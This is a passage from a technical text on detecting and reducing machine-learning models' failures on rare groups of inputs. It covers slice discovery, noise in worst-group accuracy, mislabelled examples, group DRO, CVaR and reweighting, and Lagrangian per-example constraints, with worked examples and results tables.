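A convincing cluster can still be misleading. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students clusters of images from an object detection task and asked them to describe where the model did badly. The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

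| Source of the images shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, a slice discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than showing random errors. Students' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a cluster were correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for the two methods overall. Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the clusters.

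Johnson and colleagues think the false alarms follow from how the methods work. Suppose a model misses 20% of all buses and the same share of buses photographed at night, 40 out of 200. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors might return 30 of those 40 misses and only five of the 160 night photographs that the model got right. Because the algorithm left out most of the successes, the cluster has an error rate of 86%. It also looks coherent, so a reader wrongly concludes that the model does worse at night.

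The remedy is to test the description on all matching examples, or on a fair sample of them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) offers a tool that finds every example that fits a stated description. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds a check of whether errors become more likely as examples fit the description more strongly.

False alarms also arise when someone tries many descriptions and keeps the most striking. To guard against this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, take a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compute the difference in error rates between examples with and without each property. Then they shuffle the yes and no labels among the examples and recompute, which shows how large a difference chance can produce. A property that stands out must also show a difference of at least ten points, in the same direction, on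 held-out examples.

In one analysis of Claude Haiku 4.5 on LongBench v2, a test of questions about long documents, 20 of 34 properties showed a difference of ten points or more, but none remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of properties tested. The property closest to significance had a difference of 36 points, which shrank to 5 on the held-back examples. The method worked on a task built to contain a real weakness, where the error rate was 65% for questions that needed three table lookups and 7.5% for those that needed one.

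Because of this caution, small tests miss real problems. With samples as small as theirs (115 to 160 questions), a true difference of 15 points passed both checks less than 10% of the time in simulations. The difference had to reach 36 to 47 points to pass about 80% of the time. So for a serious risk, it seems better to collect more examples for an unconfirmed group than to drop it.

### Why worst-group accuracy is noisy

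Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the listed groups, is subject to a selection effect. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of ten groups, and the test set has 100 examples of each. Chance typically moves each measured accuracy by about four points, so the lowest of the ten would average about 74%. The model would seem to have a weak group although it has none. With 1,000 examples per group, the lowest would average about 78%.

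Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, show how to tell a real gap between groups from one caused by noise. They studied classifiers that output a set of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. In one setting, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of images of water birds on land, a gap far too large to be noise. When they adjusted the sets separately for each group, the figure for the worst group rose to between 86% and 88%. Taking the lowest of four noisy figures is enough to explain the remaining shortfall.

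Comparing models adds more selection, because the researcher usually picks the best of many candidates and the worst group can differ between candidates. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured both effects in prompt optimization, where a program writes many versions of an instruction for a language model and keeps the best. They ran Gemma 3 12B with prompts from several optimizers on three tasks: detecting toxic comments about eight identity groups (CivilComments), detecting contradictions in ten genres of text (MultiNLI), and detecting toxic comments in six languages. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative examples.

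In the multilingual task the starting prompt did worst on Amharic. One optimized prompt changed the results as follows:

| | Starting prompt | Optimized prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 72.1% | 78.2% | +6.1 |
| German | 77.7% | 74.5% | −3.2 |
| Lowest of six languages | 72.1% (Amharic) | 74.5% (German) | +2.4 |

The gain on Amharic was statistically significant, but the gain in the lowest score across languages was not, because German had become the worst language. German's own drop was within the range of noise. Reporting only the lowest score would have hidden most of the improvement. The model now caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments, up from 60%, though it also flagged more harmless ones. Simply telling the model to be stricter achieved less at a similar rate of false alarms.

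On CivilComments the error was in the opposite direction. The best of 36 prompts appeared to raise worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, but chance alone would produce a best gain of 2.7 points on average. Marchenko and Somov estimated this by resampling the test examples 4,000 times, subtracting each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt was truly better than the original, and recording the largest gain each time. The lowest-scoring identity group stayed the lowest in fewer than half of the resamples, compared with about nine in ten for the other two tasks.

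Adding groups to a breakdown without adding examples makes real improvements harder to detect. On the whole MultiNLI test set, 17 of 22 optimized prompts gave a significant gain. When the researchers split the same examples into ten random groups, typically none of the prompts gave a significant gain in the minimum across groups.

Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting the gain on the initially worst group, the gain the best candidate would show by chance, and how often the worst group stays the worst under resampling. All three can be computed from saved predictions. Marchenko and Somov also advise checking a second model, because none of the four significant gains on an initially worst group carried over to GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B.

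### Reading the worst examples

Mislabelled examples and rare but valid ones can both have a high loss, so someone has to read the examples with the highest loss to tell them apart. Deleting a rare but valid example by mistake leaves the model with even less data on a kind of case it already handles poorly.

Mislabelled examples often make up a large share of the worst examples, particularly for an accurate model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test labels are wrong and the model gives the true answer on 99% of inputs. It makes about ten real errors, but its answers also differ from nearly all of the 20 wrong labels. About two-thirds of its apparent failures are mistakes in the labels.

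The most direct check is to have someone qualified label the example again without seeing the recorded label or the model's answer. If the new label matches the recorded one, the example is probably a valid case that the model gets wrong. If it matches the model's answer, the recorded label is probably wrong. If several reviewers disagree, the input may be ambiguous, like a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog.

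A few other X-rays with the same unusual feature and the same label suggest a real subtype, but those labels may still be wrong, because labeling errors can cluster in one subtype. When a radiologist reviewed the MURA images, only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease had been labeled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of the reports that supply the labels. The low AUC for that subtype may therefore be partly due to wrong labels.

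Reviewers should also relabel some low-loss examples from the same group. If they correct only the labels that differ from the model's predictions, they will miss incorrect labels that match its predictions. Those wrong predictions will still count as correct, while correct predictions that had been counted as errors will be fixed, so the measured accuracy will be too high.

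## Choosing between average, group, tail and per-input requirements

After confirming that a model fails on some inputs, a developer has to decide how strict the requirement should be. Average and pointwise constraints are two of the options. In the table, $c$ is a threshold, $g$ is a group, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are shares of the inputs, such as 5%.

| Option | In symbols | What it lets through |
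|---|---|---|
| Average constraint | $\mathbb{E}[\ell] \le c$ | Large losses that small losses elsewhere offset |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr(\ell \le c) \ge 1-\delta$ | Losses of any size on a share $\delta$ of inputs |
| Worst-group training (group DRO) | $\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g]$ | Large losses that small losses in the same group offset |
| CVaR minimization | $\min_\theta \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell)$ | Large losses that smaller ones within the worst share $\alpha$ offset |
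| Minimizing the largest loss | $\min_\theta \max_i \ell_i$ | Losses up to the lowest maximum that any model can reach |
| Pointwise constraint | $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}[\ell_0]$ subject to $\ell \le c$ almost everywhere | Losses up to $c$ |

In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, 990 have a loss of 0.05 and ten have a loss of 5. With a threshold of 0.1, the average constraint holds. A chance constraint at 99% also holds, and it would still hold if the ten losses were 5,000 each. If the inputs fall into ten groups of 100 with one bad input in each, every group has a mean loss of 0.0995, so a limit of 0.1 on each group's average holds too. But CVaR exceeds the threshold, at 5 over the worst 1% of inputs and 1.04 over the worst 5%.

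A developer can turn any of the three objectives in the table into a limit, for example by requiring CVaR to be at most $c$. The pointwise constraint implies all the other limits at the same threshold. A CVaR limit over the worst share $\alpha$ implies that at least $1-\alpha$ of the inputs have a loss of at most $c$, and that the average loss is at most $c$ in every group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the inputs. Limits on every group's average imply the same limit on the overall average if the groups cover all the inputs without overlapping. A chance constraint implies none of the others, because it doesn't limit the losses it exempts.

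For some problems, no finite limit on the loss can hold for every input. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared error. The distribution can produce values arbitrarily far from any estimate, so the largest possible loss is always infinite.

### The two-group example under each option

In the earlier example, 99% of inputs have a loss of $t^2$ and 1% have a loss of $(t-1)^2$. The options give these results, with the average loss as the objective for the three constraints:

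| Option | $t$ | Common loss | Rare loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average constraint at 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| Chance constraint: at most 0.5 on 98% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.046 |
| Pointwise constraint at 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Worst-group training | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimizing the largest loss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

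The chance constraint lets the rare group fail entirely, since the common inputs make up more than 98% of the total. Minimizing the average loss leaves the allowed failures wherever preventing them would raise that loss most, which may well be in one small group. If the developer requires anything above 99%, the answer jumps to 0.293. Chance constraints are also hard to train on directly, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the number of violations the same, so the gradient is usually zero.

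With CVaR, the worst 5% consists of the whole rare group plus common inputs that make up another 4% of the data, so the quantity to minimize is $0.2\,(t-1)^2 + 0.8\,t^2$, which is smallest at $t = 0.2$. The best $t$ would be 0.1 over the worst 10% and 0.5 over the worst 2%. CVaR thus protects a small group only if the developer sets $\alpha$ close to that group's share. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about choosing $\alpha$ when nobody has recorded the groups.

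Worst-group training and minimizing the largest loss give the same result here only because all members of a group have the same loss. Both go further than the pointwise constraint, lowering the rare loss from 0.5 to 0.25 but nearly tripling the average loss. If 0.5 was already acceptable, the lower rare loss isn't worth the higher average. Still, minimizing the largest loss finds the strictest limit that any model can meet, which is useful to know before setting a threshold.

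### When minimizing the largest loss needs fewer examples

*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) shows that even a few rare inputs in the training set can be enough if the model gets all of them right. A share $\pi$ of the training data comes from a rare scenario and the rest from a typical one, and the aim is an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on each scenario. If $\pi$ is less than $\varepsilon$, a model with an average error of $\varepsilon$ can be wrong on every rare input.

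The obvious estimate of the number of training examples needed is about $V/(\varepsilon\pi)$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. This is enough to learn the rare scenario from scratch. But typical examples already rule out most models. In face detection, they teach a model what eyes, noses and mouths look like, and a few odd cases, such as a watermelon with eye-like marks, then settle which of these features a face must have. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem gives

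$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon} + \frac{V_1}{h\,\pi}$$

where $V_1$ is the VC dimension of the models that already do well on typical inputs. The number $h$ describes a gap: each of those models has an error on rare inputs of either at most $\varepsilon$ or more than $h$.

Suppose $V$ is 100, $V_1$ is 4, $h$ is 1/8, and both $\varepsilon$ and $\pi$ are 1%. The obvious estimate is 1,000,000 examples, about 10,000 of them rare, while the theorem gives 13,200, about 132 of them rare.

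The theorem assumes yes-or-no classification with a model that can classify everything correctly, which rules out wrong labels. It also assumes that training finds a model with no mistakes on the training set. The gap is the hardest assumption to check because it concerns models that nobody has trained. If some models are only slightly wrong on the rare inputs, $h$ is close to $\varepsilon$ and much of the saving disappears.

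Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested the idea on about 274,000 small images, 28,000 of them faces. Their algorithm draws half of its training examples at random and half according to weights that grow with each example's loss. It reached zero training errors in about 30 passes through the data, whereas ordinary training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000 passes. At that error rate, most random batches of 64 contained no misclassified images to learn from. The test error was 0.14% with the new method and 0.35% with ordinary training, but we can't tell from these overall rates how much of the improvement was on rare images. The researchers had also kept only images that an earlier network classified correctly, which probably removed many outliers.

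Outliers are the main danger of this approach, because one mislabelled example can determine the largest loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest training on a random subset that is small enough to probably contain no outliers but large enough to include some rare examples. In their worked example, the chance of failure is kept to 3% only if rare examples outnumber outliers by about 4,600 to one, a ratio that few datasets are likely to reach.

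### Worst-group training

Worst-group training needs a group label for each training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it with large neural networks on three datasets:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs, of which 56 show water birds on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, which the model sorts by hair color. Only 1,387 show blond men.
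- MultiNLI has 206,175 sentence pairs. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first but contains a word such as "never".

The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and length of training | Average-loss training: average | Average-loss training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
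| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, full | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, full | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

After full training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, though it did help on Waterbirds. The networks had enough capacity to fit the training data almost perfectly, including at least 99% of the worst group. The worst group's training loss was therefore near zero, which left group DRO almost nothing to reduce, and the failures on that group appeared only on new examples.

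Group DRO worked much better once the researchers prevented the networks from fitting every training example, by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large parameters (a form of regularization). The same restrictions made average-loss training worse on the rare groups of Waterbirds and CelebA, which is the effect of limited capacity described earlier. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network trained on average loss correctly classified only 36% of the worst group's training examples, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

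Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

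A simpler alternative gives each group a fixed weight so that all groups count equally. In experiments that tuned both methods, equal weights did only slightly worse than group DRO in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI, equal weights reached 64.8%, below even average-loss training at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal weights don't account for how hard each group is. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the solution that minimizes worst-group loss, but for neural networks there may be no such set.

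Collecting different data is another option. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, found that other mixtures can do about as well as equal group sizes. In their mathematical model with four groups, equal sizes gave an accuracy of 92.1%, averaged over the groups, and a tenth of the mixtures they sampled reached at least 91.8%. They also calculate which groups to add examples to next, which can be cheaper than collecting enough examples to balance the whole dataset.

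### The objection from models that fit all their training data

The results on fully trained networks led to a general objection to reweighting. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, all reweighting methods produce nearly the same model as average-loss training. Their result covers any method that minimizes a weighted average of the losses on training examples, even if the weights change at every step. This includes fixed weights, group DRO and CVaR minimization.

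For example, suppose a linear model with three parameters predicts $\theta\cdot x$ and starts from $\theta = (0,0,0)$. One training example is $x = (1,0,0)$ with the answer 1, and the other is $x = (0,1,0)$ with the answer 2. Training changes only the first two parameters, so the model can fit both examples only by reaching $(1,2,0)$. The weights on the examples affect how quickly each parameter reaches its final value, but they don't change that value as long as they stay positive.

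Zhai and colleagues extend the argument to very wide neural networks, where the remaining difference shrinks as the width grows. For the squared loss, they assume a small learning rate, weights that settle at positive values and enough parameters to fit every example. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably lower accuracy on the training set, which agrees with the earlier experiments.

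The objection also applies to pointwise constraints when the objective and the constraint use the same loss. Each training step then minimizes a weighted average in which example $i$ has a weight of 1 plus its multiplier. If the model can fit every example, all the losses fall below the limit, the multipliers fall to zero, and average-loss training would have reached much the same result. The theorem doesn't cover requirements that conflict with the objective. For example, a language model can't both refuse unsafe prompts and stay identical to a reference model that answers them, so the example weights still affect the outcome.

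One reply is to stop training before the weights lose their effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common classes apart by step 40 and separate them from the rare ones by step 150, but it began to tell the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In the paper's simplified model, both methods eventually reach the same solution, as the theorem implies, but the rare classes are learned much sooner with reweighting.

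Another reply is to change the loss function. Cross-entropy loss falls exponentially as the model becomes more confident, so a fixed amount of extra confidence offsets a tenfold weight, and that amount becomes negligible as confidence grows. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that the weights matter even for models that fit all the data if the loss falls more slowly, as a power of the confidence.

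Developers can also retrain only a network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every data point. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose the weights in that case.

By 2025 and 2026, researchers broadly accepted the objection as a description of where long training ends, but they kept using reweighting where it still has an effect, such as in the later stages of language model training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty and trains for the worst group. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses data sources, such as coding, mathematics and safety examples, as the groups. It argues that the method should follow the worst source as it changes during training, and that evaluations still give too little weight to the worst source compared with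 the mean.

Early stopping and regularization require choosing when to stop and how much to regularize, and average accuracy is a poor guide to both choices. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker regularization, the opposite of what the worst group needs.

### Methods that need no group labels

Group labels are expensive, and sometimes nobody knows the relevant groups. The Just Train Twice method of Liu and colleagues uses a model's mistakes instead. It trains a model briefly on the average loss, then trains a second model with extra copies of the training examples the first one got wrong. On Waterbirds, those examples included 87.5% of the water birds on land.

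The method resembles CVaR minimization, which also emphasizes high-loss examples, but it performed much better. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the method's fixed list. CVaR minimization chooses the worst examples again at each step, and on Waterbirds it sometimes emphasized as few as 20% of the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when the researchers updated their method's list every 10 passes through the data, and 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

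Just Train Twice still needs group labels on a small validation set to choose its settings. For Waterbirds, 119 labeled examples were enough. Choosing the settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

Gourabathina and colleagues developed MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation) for cases with no group labels. It takes a model already trained on the average loss and uses it to weight each example in a held-out fifth of the training data. The lower the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, the larger the weight, up to a limit that prevents a few extreme examples from dominating. MARLA then finds the few directions in the model's internal features along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the output along those directions only.

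The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first four rows come from Liu and colleagues and the last four from Gourabathina and colleagues, who used a different training setup.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | Choosing settings | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR minimization | Choosing settings | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
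| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Average-loss training | None | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| CVaR minimization | None | 75.5 | 60.2 | 48.2 | 62.9 |
| Just Train Twice | None | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 51.0 |
| MARLA | None | 90.1 | 82.8 | 69.7 | 71.6 |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice did worse than average-loss training on three of these four datasets. On the MIMIC-IV intensive-care records, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%, while CVaR minimization lowered it to 38.3%. A robust objective with badly chosen settings can therefore be much worse than using no robust objective.

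Restricting the correction to a few directions seems to matter. When the correction could change the whole last layer, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. MARLA can't add information that the original model never learned to extract, and wrong labels can lead to wrong corrections.

### When the rare group itself changes

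Group DRO protects against changes in how common each group is, but it assumes that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. This is risky for a group with only a few dozen examples. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) left blond men with glasses out of the CelebA training data, then tested the models on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data.

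Their alternative also trains the model to handle small changes in each example's internal features, with larger changes for smaller groups. It reached 72.1% on the changed data and 90.4% on the original. This recovers less than half of the loss, and the test covers only one kind of change. Pointwise constraints on the training examples would face the same difficulty, because reweighting men without glasses does not add men with glasses to the data.

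In the equivalent test on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy was 91.7% after the change, down from 94.1% on the original data with corrected labels. Three species were mislabelled in the original data, and without the correction its accuracy there was only 90.6%, which made the change look like a slight improvement.

### Changing the calibration instead of the training

A developer can sometimes meet a group requirement without retraining the model. Octadion and colleagues used classifiers that output sets of labels, and chose the threshold for including a label using held-out images. They compared using one threshold for all groups with using a separate threshold for each group.

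Worst-group coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer in the group where that share is lowest. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, it differed between training methods by up to 36 percentage points when all groups shared one threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own. An ordinary model with separate thresholds did about as well (85.4%) as a robustly trained model with a shared one (85.0%), though the paper gives both figures in only one case.

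This November 2026 result is about coverage, not accuracy. A set that contains both "water bird" and "land bird" is always correct but doesn't help classify the image. Robust training still produced smaller sets for the worst group in five of the six combinations that allowed a comparison. Separate thresholds therefore suit systems that can pass uncertain cases to a person, but they don't help much if the model has to give a single answer. They also require group labels on the held-out images.

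### Matching the requirement to the harm

The choice depends mainly on whether good results on some inputs can make up for bad results on others.

| Kind of harm | Suitable option | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that add up, such as computing time or the workload of human reviewers | Average constraint | Losses on a representative sample |
| Isolated failures that a backup can handle | Chance constraint | A tolerable failure rate and a check on who bears the failures |
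| Worse service for a known group, such as speakers of one language | Worst-group training | Group labels, enough examples of each group and strong regularization |
| Large losses in unknown places | CVaR minimization or a method such as MARLA | A guess at the size of the smallest important group, or held-out data that contain the failures |
| Serious harm from any single failure, with no known safe limit | Minimizing the largest loss | Very clean labels and a model that can fit the rare cases |
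| Serious harm from any single failure, with a known limit | Pointwise constraint | A measurable loss on each input, a threshold that the model can meet and clean labels |

Developers can also combine these options. In the two-group example, requiring a loss of at most 0.5 on 98% of each group, rather than on 98% of all inputs, would change the answer from 0.01 to 0.293, the same as under the pointwise constraint. Safety training for language models can set a separate limit for each category of harm. But if a single dangerous answer could do serious damage, the limit should apply to each prompt rather than to the category's average.

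## How to train with a separate weight for each example

Limiting the loss of every example in a training set of 50,000 imposes 50,000 constraints on a single set of parameters. For simpler problems, a common method is to take an ordinary training step and then move the parameters back to the nearest permitted point. Ramirez and colleagues rule this out for neural networks because the permitted parameters form a non-convex set. Instead, they give each example a multiplier and alternate between adjusting the multipliers and training the model.

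### From constraints to weights

On a training set, the aim is to minimize the average objective while keeping every loss at or below $c$. The earlier Lagrangian for pointwise constraints then becomes an average over the examples, with a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each:

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\ell_0(f_\theta, z_i) + \lambda_i\big(\ell(f_\theta, z_i) - c\big)\Big]$$

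The original problem is equivalent to minimizing $L$ against an opponent who sees the model and then picks the multipliers that make $L$ as large as possible. If any loss exceeds $c$, the opponent can make $L$ as large as they like by raising that example's multiplier. If every constraint holds, none of the added terms can be positive, so the opponent can do no better than set all the multipliers to zero, which makes $L$ equal to the average objective. The developer must therefore satisfy every constraint, and will choose the model with the lowest average objective among those that do.

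The dual problem reverses the order. The opponent picks the multipliers first, and the developer responds with the best model for them:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_\theta\; L(\theta, \lambda)$$

This is much easier to work with, because once the multipliers are fixed, the developer only has to minimize a weighted sum of losses, which ordinary training software can do. To improve the multipliers, the opponent follows the slope of $L$. The slope with respect to $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $\ell(f_\theta, z_i) - c$, which gives the update

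$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(\ell(f_\theta, z_i) - c)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size.

### The alternating update

Suppose three examples have losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0, the threshold is 0.5, the step size is 1 and all multipliers start at zero. The update adds −0.4, −0.1 and 1.5 to the multipliers. Multipliers cannot be negative, so the new values are 0, 0 and 1.5. If there is no separate objective, the next training step uses only the third example. If the objective is the average of the same loss, the three examples have weights of 1, 1 and 2.5.

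The table continues the example with invented losses for two more rounds.

| Round | Losses | Multipliers after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.4, 2.0 | 0, 0, 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 | 0, 0.1, 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, 2.1 |

By round 3, the third example meets its limit, but its multiplier is still 2.1. If its loss stayed at 0.4, the multiplier would need 21 more updates to reach zero, and training would keep pushing the loss down in the meantime. A multiplier reflects how hard the constraint has been to satisfy, as well as whether the model satisfies it now. Ramirez and colleagues note that the delay in lowering the multiplier can push losses further below the limit than necessary.

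With a large training set, each step uses a minibatch, a small random selection of the examples:

```
set λ[i] = 0 for every training example i
for each minibatch B:
    compute ℓ0[i] and ℓ[i] for every i in B
    for every i in B:
        λ[i] = max(0, λ[i] + η * (ℓ[i] - c))
    J = average over B of (ℓ0[i] + λ[i] * ℓ[i])
    take one optimizer step on θ to reduce J, with λ held fixed
```

Each step updates only the multipliers of the examples in the minibatch. It updates them before the model because, without an objective, a model step with all multipliers at zero would do nothing.

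In theory, the developer should fully train the model before each change to the multipliers. That would take far too much compute, so Hounie and colleagues take only one model step per multiplier update, as in the pseudocode. Convergence results for this kind of shortcut require that the error in the model's training shrink over time, which is hard to check for a large network.

### Why neural networks break the usual guarantee

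When the objective and the constraints are convex, the original problem and the dual problem have the same solution under mild conditions. In the earlier two-group example, a multiplier of 40 on each rare input gave $t = 0.293$, which is also the constrained answer. A neural network's losses are not convex in its parameters, so the order in which the developer and the opponent choose can matter.

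Suppose a parameter $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, the objective is $1 - \theta^2$, and a single constraint requires $\theta \le 0.5$. The objective falls as $\theta$ grows, so the answer is $\theta = 0.5$, with an objective of 0.75. The Lagrangian is

$$1 - \theta^2 + \lambda(\theta - 0.5)$$

The Lagrangian is concave in $\theta$, so its lowest point is always at $\theta = 0$ or $\theta = 1$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the lowest point is $\theta = 1$, which violates the constraint. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it is $\theta = 0$, which satisfies the constraint but has an objective of 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the two points tie, with a Lagrangian of 0.5, so no multiplier leads to the true optimum. A method that finds the best $\theta$ at every step would raise $\lambda$ until $\theta$ jumps to 0, then lower $\lambda$ until $\theta$ jumps back to 1, repeatedly. The difference between the true optimum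 of 0.75 and the dual value of 0.5 is the duality gap.

This may matter less for large networks. With convex losses, the problem would be convex if the developer could use any average of two models' outputs as a new model. A flexible enough network can approximate such an average with some other setting of its parameters. Boero and colleagues use this argument to bound the duality gap, and Chamon and colleagues have a related result for average constraints. But the bound for pointwise constraints multiplies the approximation error by the average size of the multipliers, so it is weaker when the constraints are hard to satisfy.

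Boero and colleagues also suggest a check after training, in which developers multiply each example's multiplier by how far its loss is below the limit, then average the results. In the small example, $\lambda = 1$ and $\theta = 0$ give $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, a sign that the objective is worse than it could be because a constraint is satisfied by more than necessary. The check is useful only if the constraints hold, since a violation counts as a negative number and can cancel out positive ones.

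### Adding a quadratic term

The augmented Lagrangian adds curvature to the problem. If $v_i = \ell(f_\theta, z_i) - c$, it replaces the term $\lambda_i v_i$ with

$$\alpha\Big(v_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{2\alpha}\Big)_+^2 - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4\alpha}$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative values into zero and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Hounie and colleagues take this form from work by Rockafellar in 1974.

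With $\alpha = 2$ in the small example, the best parameter for a multiplier $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is now $\theta = 1 - \lambda/2$. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, $\theta$ moves smoothly from 1 to 0.5, where the violation is zero and the multiplier stops changing. Any $\alpha$ above 1 works here because it cancels the downward curve of the objective. For a real network, the necessary value of $\alpha$ is unknown.

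The quadratic term also changes how quickly the weights react. Differentiating it shows that an example's constraint loss now has a weight of

$$\max(0,\; \lambda_i + 2\alpha v_i)$$

which combines the accumulated multiplier with the current violation. In round 1 of the hand calculation, with $\alpha = 1$, the third example would have a weight of $1.5 + 2 \times 1.5 = 4.5$ instead of 1.5. In round 3 its weight would be 1.9 instead of 2.1, because its loss is already below the limit.

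Hounie and colleagues compared the two versions on a re-ranking task, in which a model scores ten passages for a search query and only one passage is correct. The constraint required the correct passage to outscore every other by at least 3 points, and the objective favored short passages. They measured performance by MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank), which gives a query 1 if the correct passage ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and averages over queries.

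The best score was 0.743 with the augmented version and 0.711 with the standard one. The standard version was also much more sensitive to the multipliers' step size. Its score fell from 0.711 at a step size of 1 to 0.488 at 0.001, while the augmented version's score stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The paper gives two figures, 1.5 and 2.5, for the augmented version's CVaR over the worst 5% of violations. Both are below the standard version's best of 3.54.

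Part of this advantage may come from faster changes in the weights rather than from any effect on the duality gap. Training made only ten passes through the data, so each multiplier changed about ten times. With a step size of 0.001, an example with a constant violation of 10 would end up with a multiplier of only 0.1. The augmented version with $\alpha = 1$ would immediately give the same example an extra weight of 20. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of this faster response from that of the added curvature.

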